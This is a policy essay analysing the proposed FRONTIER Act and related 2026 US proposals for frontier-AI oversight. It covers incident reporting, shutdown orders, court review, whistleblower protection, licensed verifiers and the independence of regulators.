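On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft covered frontier models, jobs, cybersecurity and research, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as a text for comment. On 23 July, they and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

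In those seven weeks, the sponsors cut the time for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), while the bill would override a narrower set of state laws with no end date. The draft also had whistleblower protections, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), but the bill has none.

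One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the bill still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A competing bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), and another bipartisan group published an outline of its own AI safety legislation on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

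The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed outside body that judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

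Because each tier requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that has spent billions but sells nothing would not be audited. Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, and the law might then not cover its developer at all.

States could no longer impose new requirements on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. They could still protect children, enforce general consumer law and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue over violations, but a federal lawsuit would take precedence. In a September letter (ARI, 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others asked the Senate instead for a federal minimum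 that states may exceed.

### What OpenAI and Amodei asked for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would decide whether to release it, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Because CAISI could not block a release, the developer would have no refusal to appeal, though it might want to contest a damaging evaluation before having to publish it. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

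This gives the government little leverage over a release, which may be why a developer would propose it. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staffing, because an overworked evaluator will miss its deadlines. Khan also warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, before there are agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap, since its limits on states would apply at once but the first safety frameworks would be due a year later.

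Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Dario Amodei called for the government to have more power in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside a framework from Anthropic. Khan describes their plan as testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Amodei also asked for protection against favouritism. Two days after the essay was published, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline with no such system in place.

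Aviation law offers one possible model for that protection. The FAA judges aircraft against published standards. If it suspends a certificate, the holder can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, which must decide emergency cases within 60 days. An AI law could likewise require the same tests for every developer and send appeals outside the testing agency. But treating developers equally does not prevent lax oversight. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

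The two companies' plans differ most when the government does nothing. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer can release its model if the evaluation misses the deadline. Under Amodei's, a model must pass before release, so officials can hold it back just by taking their time. His plan would need a deadline too.

### A shutdown under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a developer has publicly released Heron, the imaginary model unusually good at finding software flaws, and a customer reports a jailbreak to the Commerce Secretary. Under section 8, the Secretary can immediately issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this in an emergency by explaining in writing why there was no time.

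| Day | What happens if the company applies for relief on day 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the order and takes Heron offline |
| 3 | Deadline for sending four congressional committees the order and its basis |
| 16 | Deadline for the Secretary to answer a request to lift the order |
| 32 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after a hearing |
| 39 | The provisional order lapses if the Secretary decided on day 32 and has not issued a final order |
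| 129 | A final order issued on day 39 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

Unlike Anthropic in June, Heron's developer would get all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary would have to show that the evidence was adequate. The order would have to state what would end it and any repair that could remove the danger. The Secretary could suspend one use, such as scanning code, and leave the rest of the service running. The Secretary could still issue an order against all foreigners, because the bill allows restrictions on "categories of persons", but would have to connect that order to the risk.

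The main dispute would be over what counts as an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as giving help with a weapon that "is not publicly available". Minor software bugs would not qualify, but "imminent" is defined as "present or impending" and describes the risk, not the harm. A Secretary could therefore argue that a risk is present today even if any attack is years away.

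Heron's developer might answer, as Anthropic did, that rival models can do the same things. Help that anyone can buy from a competitor is arguably publicly available. But the bill separately excludes risks from information that people can already get, and only if they can get it from sources "other than a foundation model". The Secretary would cite this to argue that Congress meant to ignore what rival models can do. A judge would have to choose between the two readings.

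The company could wait a long time for that judge. The Secretary conducts the hearing or chooses the officer who does. No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, so a court may never review a provisional order that the Secretary lets lapse. Under this bill, the department could repeat the June order, which lasted 18 days, without defending it in court.

The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. It does not clearly cover a claim that officials issued a particular order to punish a critic, which is the kind of claim Anthropic won before Judge Lin. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so the company might still get a hearing. But in a short dispute it could be worse off than under the export act, which allows such claims. In a long dispute it would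 be much better off, because a court could strike down a final order as arbitrary, which the export act does not allow. Congress could fix the problem with short disputes by letting a judge review provisional orders after a week.

### The clause that names the president

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used another route, the developer could sue to block them. A president who ignored the clause would be acting against the express will of Congress, which is Justice Jackson's third category of presidential action.

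Congress tried a similar limit in 1978, when it made FISA and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" for electronic surveillance inside the country. After September 2001 the Bush administration wiretapped without FISA warrants and argued that Congress had implicitly allowed it by authorising force against al-Qaeda. In 2008 Congress specified that only an express statute could create another exception. Obernolte and Trahan's bill follows the 2008 approach, and would let another law authorise a shutdown on these grounds only if that law mentioned section 8.

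Officials could still justify an action on other grounds. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. A developer could reply that the real worry was a catastrophic cyberattack, and the clause would support that argument because it covers actions taken "in substantial part" for that reason. The clause would not stop the Pentagon from blacklisting a supplier or the FTC from investigating one. An informal request to delay a launch might count as a forbidden action, but only the developer can sue, and a developer that agrees to wait has little reason to sue.

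The bill also does not restrict the government's own use of AI, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Congress has dealt with military AI mainly through its annual defence authorisation acts, which have mostly required reporting. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons, so a defence secretary could rewrite the directive first and notify Congress afterwards. The 2025 act requires periodic reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, and states a policy that the use of nuclear weapons should require human action. None of these provisions bans a conventional autonomous weapon or restricts surveillance of Americans.

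Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law with a few paragraphs in a defence act. The Pentagon's objection that a company should not make military policy would not apply, because Congress would be setting the policy. Commanders could still object that a ban on autonomous weapons might put them at a disadvantage against an enemy that has no such ban.

### Criteria, reasons and expiry dates

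Published criteria would make it harder for officials to invent a standard after choosing a target. The administration never published the threshold that, according to an official, only Mythos had reached. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to make a technical assessment before a final order only "if the Secretary has published methods" for one, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any. Congress could set a deadline for publishing the methods and forbid final orders until they are published. Officials might still write criteria so broad that every strong model failed.

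Requiring officials to write down their reasons when they act also limits their ability to invent a justification later. Michael wrote his memorandum on Anthropic after Hegseth had announced the designation. Judges normally review an agency's decision on the reasons it gave when it acted, and sometimes they reject those reasons as false. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its explanation seemed "contrived". But the internal documents in that case were unusually revealing, and a careful official can write a plausible reason for a decision made out of spite.

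Expiry dates put the burden on the official who wants to continue an order, so a mistaken order does not last just because no one revisits it. They work poorly when the same official can renew the order. For example, presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Final orders under the FRONTIER Act last 90 days, but the Secretary can renew them without limit. Each renewal needs a new finding, which the developer can challenge in court. Congress could also require a judge's approval for a second renewal.

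### Secret evidence in court

A judge who sees only the government's secret evidence may miss something an engineer would quickly notice. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence.

An AI company could need more than that, because the secret evidence may be a technical claim about its own product. In the Guantánamo detention cases, lawyers with security clearances could read classified evidence without showing it to their clients. A similar rule would let a lawyer and an engineer with clearances test the government's account of a jailbreak. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to share everything relied on at the hearing but has no procedure for classified material, so officials would probably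 withhold some of that material and argue later about what the clause requires.

The executive branch grants security clearances, so it could obstruct this arrangement. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Perkins Coie, a firm that had represented Democrats, and a judge struck down the order two months later. A standing panel of cleared experts, chosen by the court before any dispute arose, would be harder to manipulate.

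### Congress and the people inside

Prompt reports to Congress would prevent an order from staying secret within one department. Under the FRONTIER Act's three-day rule, legislators would have learned by 15 June what Lutnick's evidence was. But members who receive secrets can rarely use them. Ron Wyden knew about the telephone-records programme when he questioned James Clapper in 2013, but could not contradict Clapper's answer in public. And since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can cancel an order only by passing a law, which a president can veto.

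Whistleblowers can reveal what the official reports leave out. Federal law protects government employees and defence contractors' staff who report serious wrongdoing through set channels, and employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. But no general federal statute protects someone at a private AI company who reports a dangerous but legal practice. California's SB 53 protects some of the employees who assess catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave that protection in place, because it overrides rules about what developers must disclose, not what their employees may report.

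Under the bill, anyone could confidentially report a serious incident to the Commerce Department, but employers could still fire employees who did so. OpenAI called for protection against retaliation in June, four months before it dismissed its three safety researchers. A statute against retaliation would let a tribunal examine the evidence in such a dispute and order reinstatement.

That would help with misconduct by companies. An employee who saw officials misusing a model would usually have to tell an inspector general or a congressional committee, because giving classified information to a journalist can be a crime. Trump dismissed many inspectors general in 2025. He also removed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, and a member of the board that hears their cases. The board then lacked a quorum for months. Letting whistleblowers go directly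 to a court would make them less dependent on officials the president can dismiss.

### An investigator and licensed verifiers

An incident investigator would establish what happened when the company and the government give different accounts, as they did about the 90-minute deadline in June. The National Transportation Safety Board plays this role for air crashes. It can subpoena records but cannot punish anyone, and courts may not use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. These limits give witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. A similar body for AI could reduce the risk that enforcement discourages companies from looking for problems.

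Without subpoena power, such a body depends on voluntary cooperation, and if it was created by executive order, a president can abolish it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022, had both weaknesses. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An AI investigator would therefore need to be established by statute. To check the government as well as companies, it would also need authority to question officials and examine military uses of AI. The Pentagon would resist that, and could withhold evidence by classifying it. The FRONTIER Act does not create an investigator and sends incident reports to the Commerce Department.

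Independent verification organisations are the bill's main source of outside evidence. They would assess the largest developers at least every six months and have a legal right of access to records, staff and systems, whereas METR has had to ask for such access. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A Secretary who acted without such a warning, or ignored one, would find that decision harder to justify.

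The developer would choose and pay its verifier, much as banks paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. To address this, the bill would set rules on conflicts of interest and require Congress's audit agency to review the market every year. It would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would attract firms to the work but remove one reason to be careful. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent of the industry.

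Those assessors would be less independent of the president. The bill has the same problem, since it requires verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry but not from the government. A Commerce under secretary licenses verifiers and can revoke their licences if they break the rules or use obsolete methods. A verifier that kept contradicting the administration could lose its business. Court appeals and fixed-term licences would give it some protection.

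### *Trump v. Slaughter* and an independent regulator

Congress could try to avoid these conflicts by giving the powers to a commission the president does not control. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns whether Congress can do this. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service was inconsistent with his priorities. The FTC's statute lets a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

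Lower courts ruled for Slaughter. On 22 September 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case. It agreed to decide whether the limit on removal violates the separation of powers and whether a court can reinstate a removed official. At the hearing that December, most justices seemed inclined to side with Trump. Slaughter was still out of office when the FTC sent its subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026.

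Trump's lawyers argue that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the people who use it. On that view, nobody can punish a bad regulator unless the president, who answers to voters, can fire them. Slaughter's side answers that Congress has created independent commissions for more than a century to keep some decisions away from a single politician. Both arguments apply to AI, because a commission whose members the president couldn't fire might resist a demand to punish Anthropic, or might grow close to the companies it regulated.

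Anyone drafting an AI law now should assume that the president can remove the regulator. A seven-year term would give little protection if the president could end it early. In 2025 the Supreme Court suggested that the Federal Reserve is an exception because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI agency would have trouble claiming the same status. The FRONTIER Act doesn't try to make the regulator independent. The Secretary serves at the president's pleasure, appoints the under secretary and can overrule the under secretary's advice.

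The practical alternative is to give oversight to people the president cannot dismiss. Federal judges can review orders, state attorneys general can sue companies, and the Government Accountability Office can audit the department for Congress. The office could report that a shutdown was unjustified but could not lift it, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

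### Before a crisis or after one

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they know whether they will need to. Building a competent agency takes years, while models improve in months, so a government that waits for proof of danger may be unable to respond in time. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection, testing capacity, better security for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but barely slow the companies.

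Most of that list gives the government knowledge rather than control, and a government that understands a model is less likely to shut it down by mistake. The call for "appropriately flexible authorities" is harder to accept, given how flexibly Lutnick used export law in June. Flexible technical definitions are easier to defend than flexible grounds for punishing a company, and a law can allow the first without the second.

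The USA PATRIOT Act shows what may happen if Congress waits for a crisis before legislating. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The Senate had passed it 98 to 1 and the House 357 to 66, and many members had no time to read the final text. The Justice Department had wanted some of the Act's powers for years. Congress set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Section 215, the basis for the telephone-records programme, was one of the two that stayed temporary. Its expiry date gave Congress repeated chances to reconsider it, but Congress did so seriously only after Snowden's leak.

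A disaster involving AI could produce a similar law, with broad shutdown powers and little court review. If Congress passed limits beforehand, legislators would have a text to start from, and anyone who wanted to remove a safeguard would have to say so. The safeguards might still not survive, because a frightened Congress could amend the law as easily as pass a new one.

Critics of acting now can point out that the FRONTIER Act would itself expand executive power. The Secretary, who today has to stretch export law, would have a statute written for shutdowns. That would move the president into Jackson's first category, where courts defer most. This would be a strong reason to reject the bill if the government couldn't otherwise stop a model, but that has been hard to argue since June 2026. The bill would put a legally doubtful power on secure footing and add many limits where there are now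 few. This is worthwhile if Congress closes the gap in court review and makes the clause that binds the president hard to evade.

Trump has little reason to sign away that flexibility. He might accept some limits in return for preempting state AI laws, which the companies also want. Otherwise supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and in September Roll Call found that no AI bill had enough support even to reach a vote. A scandal or a disaster could change that. Congress passed FISA after learning that officials had spied on Americans, and it passed the Patriot Act after the 9/11 attacks.
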